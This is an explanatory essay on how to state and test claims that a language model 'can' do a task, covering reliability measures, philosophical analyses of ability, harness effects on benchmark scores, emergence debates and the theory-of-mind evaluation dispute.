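# When can a language model be said to be able to do something? Single failures, reliability, adversarial tests and burden of proof

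## What does it mean to say that a language model can do something?

A capability claim is a statement that a model can do a particular task, such as multiplying four-digit numbers or finding security holes in software. Developers make such claims when they release a model, customers act on them when they buy access, and safety researchers worry about them when the task is dangerous. People usually check a claim by collecting many examples of the task into a benchmark, running the model on them and counting the right answers.

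People who look at the same counts still disagree about whether the model "can" do the task. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, give the example of theory of mind, the ability to work out what somebody else believes. Different groups tested models for it on different samples of questions and reached different conclusions. Researchers could settle such disputes only informally, by pointing to a surprising failure or showing that some peculiarity of the test questions explained the successes. Part of the trouble is that "capability" has no agreed definition, according to Anwar and colleagues. *Position* (2025), which calls for a theory of capability behind every evaluation, criticizes people for treating benchmark scores as measurements of something they have never specified.

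### From prompt to answer

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with many numerical settings, called weights, that developers adjust by training it on enormous amounts of text. The function takes a prompt as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the function again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

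The picking step, called sampling, usually involves chance, so the same prompt can produce a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. A setting called temperature controls the amount of chance. At temperature zero the program always takes the most probable token, yet on most commercial services the answers can still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) traces this to how servers process many users' requests together in batches. The size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add numbers, and because computers round as they go, a different order gives a slightly different sum. The answer a user gets therefore depends a little on how busy the server is.

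Rewording a question usually changes whether a model answers correctly more often than repeating the question does. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked four models questions from three benchmarks, using seven equivalent wordings of each question and five attempts at each wording. When Qwen-3 8B, a small model, answered a set of factual questions, two answers to the same wording differed in correctness 6.6 per cent of the time, and two answers to different wordings did so 17.2 per cent of the time. The same pattern appeared in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

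Tools and output limits also affect whether a model succeeds. A model that must answer at once can do only a fixed amount of computation before the first token of its answer, which is too little for many problems that need a chain of steps. If it is allowed to write out intermediate steps first, it does another round of computation for each new token. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that the same model can go from failure to success on the same problem because the tester lets it write out more steps. A tool such as a program interpreter can do steps that the model does badly by itself, such as counting.

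### The parts of a capability claim

The claim "the model can multiply" is incomplete. To test it, someone has to specify the model, the task, the range of inputs, the success condition (the rule that decides whether an attempt succeeds) and the background conditions (the prompt, sampling settings, tools, and time and output limits that the tester sets).

The range of inputs is easy to leave out of a capability claim. Anwar and colleagues suggest writing such a claim as *f*|<sub>A</sub> ≈ *g*, meaning "model *f* has capability *g* over domain A". If *g* is addition, A might be all whole numbers or only those below a thousand, and the claim can be true for only the smaller domain. The domain may also exclude inputs that a person would expect it to include. Anwar and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 counted much less accurately when the right answer was a number that rarely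 appears in text, such as 83, than when it was a common one, such as 100. A person who can count to 100 can also count to 83, and a tester who assumes the same of a model may claim too wide a range.

How often each input comes up also matters. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, borrows from software engineering the idea of an operational profile, a list of the demands a system meets in use and how often each occurs. Two people can run the same program and see very different failure rates because one of them keeps sending the inputs on which it fails.

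The success condition for multiplication is trivial. Whether an email has an acceptable tone depends on who wants the email. To test whether a model can "resolve a billing dispute", the tester must first decide where the task ends and whether handing the customer over to a human counts as a failure. Zhao also distinguishes a failure from the judgement that one occurred, since the person or program marking the output can be wrong.

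The first item on the list, the model, causes a lot of confusion even though it looks the simplest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, distinguishes an AI model from an AI system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Developers also put extra software, called scaffolding, around a model so that it can plan ahead and act on the world.

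Results from 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, show how much a score can depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) compared the official harness with OpenAI's own, which retained the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's. A few weeks later, the benchmark's operator, ARC Prize, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between requests. The news site TNW, in *OpenAI's AGI number came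 from a harness, not the model*, noted that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the second figure came from the standard harness.

TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction, because the adapter supplied memory, not solutions to the games. But the two scores measure the model with different software, and a claim about "Astra" can't be checked unless it specifies that software. A customer who will only use the finished product needs a claim about the model and its software together, while someone worried about misuse has to consider what the model could do in any scaffold a capable person might build around it.

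Sometimes a model's surroundings, such as its prompt, supply part of the ability. Anwar and colleagues describe a model that can add but not multiply. When a prompt explains in full how to multiply by repeated addition, the model multiplies. They regard it as an open question whether the prompt revealed an ability or created one. This question affects every result of elicitation, the effort to find prompts, tools or training that bring out what a model can do.

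### Possibility, reliability and universal claims

Even with all the parts filled in, "can" has at least three meanings, and different evidence counts against each.

| Claim | It holds if the model | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility claim | succeeds at least once under some conditions | proof that it fails under all conditions |
| Reliability claim | succeeds at or above a stated rate on a stated range of inputs and conditions | a measured rate clearly below the stated one, on inputs from that range |
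| Universal claim | succeeds on every input in a stated range | a single failure within the range |

A possibility claim is easy to prove and very hard to refute. One success proves it, but even after a thousand failures, another prompt or a longer time limit might have worked. The claim is also weak, since a program that printed random digits would eventually print the correct answer to a multiplication problem. One failure refutes a universal claim, and no number of successes proves it unless the range of problems is small enough to test completely and the model gives the same answer each time.

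One failed attempt cannot refute a reliability claim. The claim that a model multiplies correctly 99 times in 100 predicts about one failure per hundred attempts, so only a clearly higher failure rate over many attempts would count against it. Of the three claims, a single failure can refute only the universal one, and only if the input lies within the stated range and the answer was graded correctly.

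Much of the quarrelling over single examples comes from mixing these up. One person posts a screenshot of a wrong sum and concludes that the model cannot do arithmetic, which follows only if "can" meant "always does". Another posts a correct proof and concludes that it can do mathematics, which follows only if "can" meant "has done so once". (Philosophers have their own, older analyses of "can", which cut across these three.)

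### One hundred multiplication problems

Suppose a tester gives a model 100 multiplication problems, ten times each, with the same prompt and settings. The model solves 70 of the problems every time, 20 of them five times out of ten, and the other 10 never.

The model can do 90 of the 100 problems if one success is enough, but only 70 if it must succeed at every attempt. Its average success rate over all thousand attempts is (70 × 10 + 20 × 5 + 10 × 0) / 1000 = 80 per cent. Each of these figures is a fair reading of "can do". The standard measures for the first two are pass@k, for at least one success in *k* attempts, and pass^k, for success in all *k*.

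Suppose a model always solves 70 of a benchmark's 100 problems, solves another 20 half the time, and never solves the remaining 10. With one attempt per problem, it would score about 80. About half of its 20 or so wrong answers would be on problems it sometimes solves, but the score wouldn't show which ones. A second model that always solves 80 of the problems and never solves the other 20 would have the same average score. A user who can check each answer and try again is better off with the first model, which can solve 90 problems rather than 80, while a user who needs the right answer every time is better off with the second, which reliably solves 80 rather than 70.

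The figures also depend on the user's mix of problems. Someone whose work involves only the first 70 problems never sees the first model fail. With the same model and settings, a user who draws half of their problems from the 20 uncertain ones and half from the 10 hopeless ones gets a right answer a quarter of the time.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is common. Faghih and colleagues ran more than twenty models on six benchmarks, varying the wording of each question instead of repeating it. They call a question reliable for a model if the model answers every tested wording correctly, absent if it answers none correctly, and brittle if it answers only some correctly. On two mathematics benchmarks and one of tool use, between 20 and 24 per cent of questions were brittle for the typical model. The share was 37 per cent on a test of general knowledge and 55 per cent on one set of factual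 questions. Many of the models were small, so the shares may differ for the strongest systems of 2026. A label such as "absent" also covers only the wordings tested, typically seven to ten per question. Among 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages, about half swapped order, as in the invented example, depending on whether a model had to answer at least one of five wordings correctly or all five.

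### Competence and performance

Many capability claims are about the underlying capacity behind a model's test results. Cognitive scientists call this capacity "competence" and what an observer sees on a given test "performance", terms that go back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. An anxious student who knows the material can fail an exam, and a student who doesn't know it can pass by cheating. Millière and Rathkopf define the terms without assuming that a model "knows" anything. In their version, performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

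A language model can resemble either student. If the answers to the 70 problems were in its training text and it had memorized them, it would get them right ten times out of ten without being able to multiply. The reliability claim would still be true of those 70 problems but would not hold for new numbers, which is one more reason to state the range of problems it covers. The anxious student is like a model that fails for some reason other than lacking the ability being tested. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions tests in which the model has to say what a person with a false belief will do. A model that has completed only its first stage of training may be unable to answer in the required format, yet still give the correct continuation a higher probability than the wrong one.

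Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance to models in only one direction. Researchers are quick to suspect that a model did well without being competent, but slow to suspect that a competent model did badly. The complaint is reasonable, but anyone who blames a failure on unfavourable conditions should be able to name the condition and show that the model succeeds once it changes. Otherwise any failure could be explained away, and a claim of competence would be as hard to refute as a possibility claim.

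### Absent, partially present, robustly present

Anwar and colleagues propose that researchers distinguish between claims that an ability is completely absent, partially present or robustly present, instead of asking simply whether a model has it. In the example, the model's ability to multiply is partially present over the 100 problems. Its record on the 70 problems it always gets right is at least consistent with robust presence over those problems.

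The three claims require different evidence. Showing partial presence requires some successes that are due to neither luck nor memorisation. Showing robust presence requires a stated range and enough evidence from across it. Complete absence is the hardest to establish, because better prompts and further training often bring out behaviour that earlier tests missed. It is also the most important of the three claims when the ability is dangerous. Anwar and colleagues list as an open problem how to prove that a model lacks an ability without testing it on every possible input.

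## Is an ability a yes-or-no matter or a matter of degree?

People talk about abilities both as yes-or-no matters and as matters of degree. A person either can or can't swim, but some people swim better than others. Anwar and colleagues' scheme combines the two by classing abilities as absent, partial or robust.

Philosophers have argued for over a century about what it means to say that a person "can" do something. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply one strand of that debate to language models. They define a capability as something a model either has or lacks. But their definition includes the word "reliably", and reliability is a matter of degree. Other authors treat the degree of reliability as the ability itself.

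### From one success to reliable success

Harding and Sharadin begin with a deliberately naive test. The tester picks one query, an instance of the task such as a pair of numbers to add, and runs the model on it once, with one prompt and one group of settings. The tester concludes that the model has the ability if it succeeds and lacks it if it fails.

Their running example is Kevin, an imaginary expert who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If someone hands him a single vase, he can be right by guessing or wrong because the room is dark.

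To show how little one success proves, Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its prompt and picks each token at random from its vocabulary, with equal probability. UNIFORM therefore has some chance of producing any answer that any language model could give. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular three-token answer is about one in 125 trillion. If one possible success were enough for an ability, UNIFORM would be able to prove theorems and translate Finnish. Harding and Sharadin conclude that UNIFORM has almost no abilities, and that an ability requires success across a range of queries.

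A better definition is that a model is able to do a task if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds across queries. They call this the orthodox analysis and believe most practitioners hold it. It combines the possibility and reliability claims from the previous section, since the conditions need only exist, but the model must succeed reliably under them. Kevin's failures in the dark no longer count against him, because he does well in good light. Likewise, a model that fails with one prompt but reliably succeeds with another has the ability.

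### Right answers for the wrong reason

The orthodox analysis still counts successes that have nothing to do with the ability. Kevin might have seen all the vases before and memorised which were forgeries. Or he might be sorting them by how worn they look, in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the worn ones.

Harding and Sharadin give a similar example for models. A user instructs a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but nobody would call this evidence that it can add. Trying other sums would expose this trick, but not a prompt template that inserts the right answer to each question for the model to repeat. With that template, almost any model would succeed reliably, so on the orthodox analysis it would have almost any ability.

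The same problem has arisen in real tests. Harding and Sharadin cite a 2019 experiment on BERT, an early language model that scored well at judging whether a conclusion follows from premises. Three crude rules could explain most of its success, including one that accepted any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When the experimenters wrote examples on which the rules gave wrong answers, the model did much worse. Harding and Sharadin also cite a study that found GPT-4 had largely memorised a dataset for testing causal reasoning.

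To exclude such coincidences, Harding and Sharadin adapt the conditional analysis of ability, which the philosopher G. E. Moore put forward in 1912. On Moore's view, a person can do something if she would do it if she chose to. Harding and Sharadin replace choosing with trying. They say that a model "tries" to do a task when aiming at the task is the best explanation of its output, without claiming that the model has intentions or a will. On their view, a model is able to do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across queries when it "tries" to do the task.

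They also offer a behavioural test of whether a model is trying to do a task. Its output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same otherwise. For addition, replacing 23 with 24 matters, while rewording "what is 23 + 34" as "what is the sum of 23 and 34" does not. The model told to output 57 fails the first half, because it still outputs 57 when asked for 24 + 34. A model told to output a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second half, because a harmless rewording is likely to change its answer.

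A model can pass this test and still get the answer wrong. If it gives 56 for every wording of 23 + 34 and 57 for every wording of 24 + 34, it is trying to add, but its answers are one too low.

The full evaluation has four steps:

1. The tester decides how to test the task and generates many queries.
2. The tester runs each query under several sets of background conditions.
3. Using a test chosen in advance, the tester discards every output that does not come from trying to do the task.
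4. The model has the ability if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the queries that remain. Otherwise it lacks the ability.

The account usefully separates how often a model attempts a task from how often its attempts succeed, which a plain score combines. According to Harding and Sharadin, putting a few solved examples in a prompt makes a model more likely to attempt the intended task, while letting it write out its reasoning makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly reduces how often it tries, so a refusal is weak evidence that the model couldn't have complied.

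Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the behavioural test can't distinguish two abilities that would produce the same behaviour under all conditions. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, which leaves almost no irrelevant changes to use in the second half of the test. In such cases they think researchers may have to look at the computation inside the model.

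### What happens to the discarded attempts

The third step seems to let a model's defender excuse any failure by saying that the model wasn't really trying.

The behavioural test tends to exclude the queries that a model answers unreliably. Take the model from the earlier example, which solves 70 of 100 multiplication problems every time, 20 of them half the time and 10 never. Suppose its answers to the last 30 also change whenever the tester rewords the question. Applied strictly, the test excludes all 30, because it requires answers to stay the same under irrelevant changes. The model always solves the remaining 70, so it counts as perfectly reliable even though its average success rate across all 100 problems is 80 per cent.

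That result is wrong, or at least misleading. Someone who keeps making slips in long multiplication is still multiplying, though not very well. The definition is more lenient than the test, since "multiplying with frequent errors" may well be the best explanation of the unreliable answers. Harding and Sharadin also do not insist that the test is the only way to detect trying. But anyone who runs their evaluation needs some test, and a strict one will make an inconsistent model look better than it is.

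Harding and Sharadin make the verdict depend on how many queries the tester discards. The more queries a model tries, the better the evidence. They warn against claiming an ability in areas where the model tries on only a narrow range of queries, and suggest that testers may then need to examine its internal states as well. Testers must also choose the test in advance, which stops them from inventing an excuse after seeing a failure. In the multiplication example, a tester who follows this advice would report that 30 of the 100 problems were discarded and limit the claim to the kind of problem that remained. Readers could then see which failures were excused, although Harding and Sharadin don't say how many discarded queries are too many.

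A different difficulty arises when a model never tries. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, retells a well-known objection to conditional analyses of human ability, on which a person can do something if they would succeed on trying. Larry would succeed if he tried to take a piece of red candy from a bowl, but a pathological aversion to it makes him unable to try. The analysis implies that he can take a piece, yet that seems wrong.

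Harding and Sharadin recognize that a perfectly trained model would raise the same problem. If no prompt could ever get a model to attempt hate speech, most people would say that training had removed the ability, even though it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. As a possible fix, they suggest requiring that some suitable action be "practically available" to the model, and measuring availability by how likely the model is to produce that kind of output. This adds a second matter of degree to a yes-or-no definition.

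The first was "reliably", and Harding and Sharadin give no figure for it. They let the threshold vary with the capability, and note that for a harmful one, such as producing hate speech, people may be concerned if the model does it in any situation. This is sensible, but it means two testers can accept the whole account, agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a model has the capability.

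### Ability as a share of situations

Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, a philosophical book about people rather than machines, starts from the idea that abilities come in degrees. She compares "able" with "tall". How much height counts as tall depends on the context, so a child can be tall for kindergarten but too short to reach the window sill. Similarly, someone who has driven only once or twice can truthfully say "I can drive" when a car has to be moved across an empty parking lot, and "I can't" when it has to be driven across a crowded city.

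On her view, a person has the ability to do something if she does it in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do it. The proportion is

success rate = (situations in which she intends to do it and does) / (situations in which she intends to do it).

Jaster distinguishes this rate from a track record, which covers only the attempts someone has made. A track record is evidence about the rate but can differ from it. An archer who has shot only on calm days may have a perfect record and still miss most of the time in wind. If the relevant situations include windy days, her success rate is much lower than her record. A benchmark score is also a track record in this sense.

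How well somebody does a thing also matters. Jaster separates reliability, the range of situations in which a person manages the task at all, from achievement, the quality of what she does. In a simple model she combines the two as

SR = (m × R) + (n × A),

where R is reliability, A is average achievement with failures counted as zero, and the context sets the weights m and n.

Suppose one model translates every sentence passably, with reliability R = 1 and achievement A = 0.6, while another translates four sentences in five superbly and produces nonsense for the fifth, with R = 0.8 and A = 0.76. With equal weights, the first model scores 0.80 and the second 0.78. If achievement gets a weight of 0.8 and reliability 0.2, the scores become 0.68 and about 0.77, and the second model counts as the more able translator. So even a graded account can't rank these two models until someone decides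 how much reliability and achievement each matter.

The view can apply to language models even if they have no intentions. Jaster extends it to things people do without intending to, such as digesting or hearing, by counting situations that contain a suitable trigger instead of an intention. For a model, the trigger could be a prompt. The tester would then count every response to a suitable prompt, without first deciding whether the model was trying. A model that relied on memorised answers would have a low success rate as long as the relevant situations included new questions.

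The weak point is the word "proportion", because there are infinitely many possible situations and a share of an infinite set has no obvious meaning. Jaster answers that mathematicians can assign sizes to infinite sets, but admits that finding the right way to do so here is far from trivial.

The number of possible prompts for a language model is finite, because vocabulary and prompt length are both limited, but nearly all of them are gibberish. We would learn almost nothing about the prompts people write from counting them all equally, so the tester has to decide how much weight to give each kind. For a claim about a particular use, those weights come from the operational profile, which Zhao borrows from software engineering.

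### Ability as a level of difficulty

Educational testing offers another way to grade an ability. Instead of measuring how often somebody succeeds on a fixed set of questions, the tester looks for the difficulty at which success falls to one half. This convention belongs to item response theory, a family of statistical methods that place test-takers and questions on a common scale. (Time horizons apply the same idea to the length of tasks.)

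Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, apply the convention to language models. They described increasing levels of demand on 18 scales, including logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on each scale, from 0 to "5 or above", and its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people. For each scale, the researchers kept only the questions that were rated no higher on any other scale, and fitted a curve to a model's success rate at each level.

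For Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, the curve for natural science crossed one half at a level of 4.3, which Zhou and colleagues take as the model's ability. The model has an even chance of answering a question correctly at that level, a better but not certain chance at level 3, and a worse chance at level 5.

Zhou and colleagues contrast the model's ability of 4.3 with an ordinary score. The model answered 62 per cent of the natural science questions correctly. If someone added 500 copies of each level 5 question to the test, the same model's score would drop below 40 per cent. Its success rate at level 5 would not change, so the curve and the ability figure would stay the same. In most versions of item response theory, a question's difficulty depends on who got it right, so a model's estimated ability can shift when testers add other models to the pool. Zhou and colleagues avoid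 this by rating difficulty from written descriptions, but their figures then depend on the accuracy of those ratings.

A single number also hides how steeply success falls. The usual curve is

P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−s(a − d)</sup>),

where P is the chance of success, a the ability, d the difficulty and s the steepness. Take two invented models that both have an ability of 4.3, one with a steepness of 1 and the other with a steepness of 3. At level 3 the first succeeds 79 per cent of the time and the second 98 per cent. Someone who needs 95 per cent success could use the first model only up to a level of about 1.4, but the second up to about 3.3. The halfway point is a convenient place to compare models, and a poor guide to what a user can rely on.

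With some abilities, models go from reliable to unreliable much more abruptly. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked more than a hundred variants of language models to count identical items, such as a row of the letter *a* separated by commas. They gave each model 16 sequences of random length within a range, moved on to longer ones if the error stayed below 5 per cent, and then narrowed down the length at which the model stopped being reliable, which they call its counting capacity.

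Most of the way up to its capacity a model counted perfectly. Beyond it, the model did not merely miss by one or two but often jumped to a round number such as 500 or 1,000. Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small model, made its first error at 27 items and soon began to answer 60, and later 100. Newer models often had larger capacities, but all of them stopped far short of the length of text that they could accept. (The preprint dates from May 2026, so it does not cover that year's later models.)

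Dai and Fan conclude that all language models are "incapable of basic counting". This follows only if "counting" means counting to any length. A model with a capacity of 200 can count 150 letters, which is enough for many purposes. Their stronger point is that changing the letter or the separator shifted the capacity of several models, which would be odd if the models were applying a general rule of adding one for each item. Dai and Fan think the models instead run through a limited supply of internal states, like a child counting on fingers. If so, a capacity of 200 measured with one letter and separator might not hold for another.

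The counting results also show why Harding and Sharadin's guard is needed. A model that has lost count and answers 500 will often still answer 500 when the tester adds another letter, so by the behavioural test it is no longer trying to count. If the tester discards those answers, the model counts reliably whenever it tries, and the failures beyond its capacity disappear from the record. The guard blocks the conclusion that the model can count to any length, because it limits the claim to lengths below the boundary, where all the remaining attempts lie. The useful result is then the position of that boundary, which is a number.

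### How scoring can make gradual change look sudden

The scoring method can also make an ability look like a yes-or-no matter. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and counts as correct only if all 20 are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*<sup>20</sup>.

| Accuracy per token | Fully correct answers |
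|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 per cent |
| 0.90 | 12 per cent |
| 0.95 | 36 per cent |
| 0.99 | 82 per cent |

A model that improves from 0.80 to 0.90 still fails nearly every time. The next improvement, from 0.90 to 0.99, is about the same size, but after it the model usually succeeds. Someone who saw only the right-hand column might think the model had suddenly gained a new ability.

This arithmetic became important in a debate about larger models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and his colleagues replied that such jumps could be a "mirage" created by the researchers' choice of score. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, reports that smoother scores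 remove some of the jumps but others remain.

Combining several easy tasks into one has the same effect. Zhou and colleagues describe an exercise of ten simple additions that counts as correct only if every sum is right. A model that gets each sum right 95 per cent of the time would complete the exercise only about 60 per cent of the time, although the sums are no harder. They warn that testers who make benchmarks harder in this way underestimate what models can do.

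All-or-nothing scoring is still right for some tasks. A 20-character password with 19 correct characters does not work, so the change from 12 to 82 per cent is real for someone who needs the password. But a sudden change in the score does not by itself show a sudden change inside the model. Some sudden changes also appear without all-or-nothing scoring. Dai and Fan measured how far off the models' counts were, as well as whether they were exact, and the errors still jumped at the boundary. Their result is about what happens when a given model faces longer tasks, though, while the debate about emergence is about larger models on the same task.

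### Where to put the threshold

Several papers from 2026 try to combine a graded measurement with a yes-or-no verdict. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items, so no single item can show whether a model has it. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present if average performance stays significantly above a baseline and holds up when the questions and prompts are slightly reworded.

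That can be an easy standard to meet, depending on the baseline. On questions with four options, guessing gets 25 per cent right on average. A model that answered 27 per cent of 10,000 such questions correctly would beat guessing by a statistically significant margin, but few people would say it could do the task.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds for a model's probability of success on a task. Below the lower one, which is close to zero, success is practically impossible. Above the higher one, which someone still has to choose, the model solves the task reliably. Tasks between the two form a frontier on which results vary a lot. These three groups resemble the absent, brittle and reliable questions of Faghih and colleagues, but depend on the probability of success instead of how many wordings the model gets right.

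A yes-or-no claim can depend on a graded quantity, as "tall" depends on height. The person making such a claim has to state the threshold, how much weight each kind of input gets, how the tester scores partly correct answers, and which outputs the tester left out, as well as the inputs and background conditions that any capability claim needs. For example, "The model can multiply" might become "with this prompt and no tools, the model gives the exact product for at least 95 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of four-digit numbers, counting every output". If the 100 problems in the invented example were such a sample, the model's score of 80 per cent would miss this threshold but meet one of 75 per cent.

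The exact threshold often makes little difference. UNIFORM fails any sensible threshold, and a model counting well within its capacity passes nearly all of them. For a model that succeeds 60 or 80 per cent of the time, the verdict depends mostly on the threshold chosen, so the success rate is more informative than the verdict.

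## Does one failure refute the claim?

A success rate gives every question the same weight, so one wrong answer in a hundred costs a model one percentage point. Some researchers think this can be badly misleading, because a single failure on a well-chosen question may show that the model used a trick to get the other 99 right. The sharpest version of this argument comes from a dispute that began in 2023 about whether language models have theory of mind. The early experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long overtaken, but researchers still disagree about how to interpret the results.

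### The mislabelled bag

Psychologists test theory of mind in children with false-belief tasks, in which a character believes something that the child knows is false. An experimenter might show a child a crayon box with sweets in it and ask what someone who hasn't looked inside will expect to find. To answer "crayons", the child has to set aside what she knows and consider what the other person knows.

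In 2023 Michal Kosinski turned such tasks into short stories for language models and described the results in a preprint, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. Ullman (2023) later altered one of these stories for *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. In Kosinski's version, a bag contains popcorn but is labelled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and can't see into it. She reads the label.

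Kosinski gave GPT-3.5 the story followed by an unfinished sentence, and recorded the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. When the sentence was about what Sam sees when she opens the bag, the model gave "popcorn" 100 per cent. When it was about what she believes is in the bag, the model gave "chocolate" 99 per cent. A third sentence said that Sam was delighted to have found the bag and left the model to fill in what she loved eating. It gave "chocolate" 82 per cent.

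In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 gave a 98 per cent probability to John thinking the cat is in the basket. Kosinski concluded that the best models did about as well on these tasks as nine-year-old children.

The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, appeared in 2024 and covered 11 models. To prevent the models from relying on memorised examples, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks by hand, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field. Each task consisted of eight short stories, two with a mistaken character and six with a character who knows the truth, and a model had to answer all eight correctly to solve it. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks, which Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating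 Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, give as the level of a six-year-old. (The preprint and the article used different tests, so the lower age does not mean that GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5.)

Kosinski concluded that the standard tests are valid and language models now have theory of mind. He argued that the only alternative was that the models lack it and psychologists need to rethink the tests they use on children.

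### Eight altered stories

Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, made small changes to the stories that affect what a character knows. In the first, the bag is transparent plastic, so Sam can see the popcorn and the label should no longer mislead her. GPT-3.5 still put the probability that she believes the bag is full of chocolate at 95 per cent.

He made four changes to each story and, after each change, asked what the character believes and then what Sam loves eating or where the character will look for the cat. The table gives the probability of the wrong answer.

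| Change to the story | Belief | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95 per cent | 36 per cent |
| Sam cannot read | 98 per cent | 78 per cent |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her what is in the bag | 97 per cent | 81 per cent |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87 per cent | 63 per cent |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94 per cent | 90 per cent |
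| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around the room | 97 per cent | 74 per cent |
| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | 97 per cent | 94 per cent |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99 per cent | 54 per cent |

GPT-3.5 preferred the wrong answer in 15 of the 16 cases. The exception was the second question about the transparent bag, where it gave "popcorn" a probability of 58 per cent. An earlier version of Ullman's paper had listed that case as a failure too. He traced the error to an accidental double space before one of the sentences, which had made "chocolate" the more likely word. A model whose answer depends on a stray space is probably not working out what Sam can see. This sensitivity also makes any single answer, right or wrong, weak evidence of what the model can do.

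The 15 failures do not give a failure rate, since Ullman chose the changes himself and did not list every case he tried. The cat stories are also flawed because they all keep Kosinski's remark that John doesn't know what happened in the room while he was away. That seems to conflict with a story where Mark has just phoned to tell him, so a careful reader might take the remark as a hint that John is mistaken. But GPT-3.5 also failed the bag stories, which contain no such hint.

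### Why a failure might outweigh a hundred successes

Ullman argues that "the zero-hypothesis for model evaluation in intuitive psychology should be skeptical", meaning that testers should assume a model lacks theory of mind until the evidence shows otherwise. Ullman also argues that "outlying failure cases should outweigh average success rates". Neither is the same as saying that one failure refutes a claim of ability.

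He supports the first by pointing out that people are prone to seeing faces in clouds and attributing moods to the wind, and are likely to see a mind in anything that writes fluent sentences. He therefore thinks it wrong to start by treating the two possibilities as equally likely.

He argues for the second by analogy. Suppose a machine answers a hundred questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 correctly, then fails completely at 213 × 261. Its average is above 99 per cent, but it would be silly to report that it multiplies with 99 per cent success. It behaved just as a machine that had memorised a table of small products would, whereas a general method of multiplying should also work on larger numbers.

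The analogy works because the machine fails on 213 × 261, which a table of small products doesn't contain. A machine with a general method and a machine with a memorised table would both get the hundred easy products right, so only the large product can distinguish between them. Getting it right would also have been more informative than getting the hundred easy ones right. If the machine had got the large product right and slipped on 3 × 7, that failure would have been just as much an outlier but would have meant very little. Ullman's rule is too broad as a rule about outliers, but it is sound for questions on which the rival explanations predict different answers.

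People fail such tests too. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 613 people, who each read either a short false-belief story or a matching one in which the character knows the truth. About 17 per cent of their answers were wrong, yet nobody would conclude that one adult in six lacks theory of mind. James Strachan and his colleagues found in 2024 that people did relatively poorly even on the transparent-container test.

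Ullman's paper doesn't directly answer this objection. He comes closest when he rejects Kosinski's dilemma because people judge minds by more than answers to test questions. We can ignore a recorded message that tells us to have a nice day, but it would be rude to ignore a person who said the same. Similarly, he thinks a test can be valid for children and still prove little about a language model, which has read vastly more text than any child and is probably built very differently. The same reasoning would excuse an adult who gets a story wrong, since we have plenty of other evidence that adults understand one another's beliefs.

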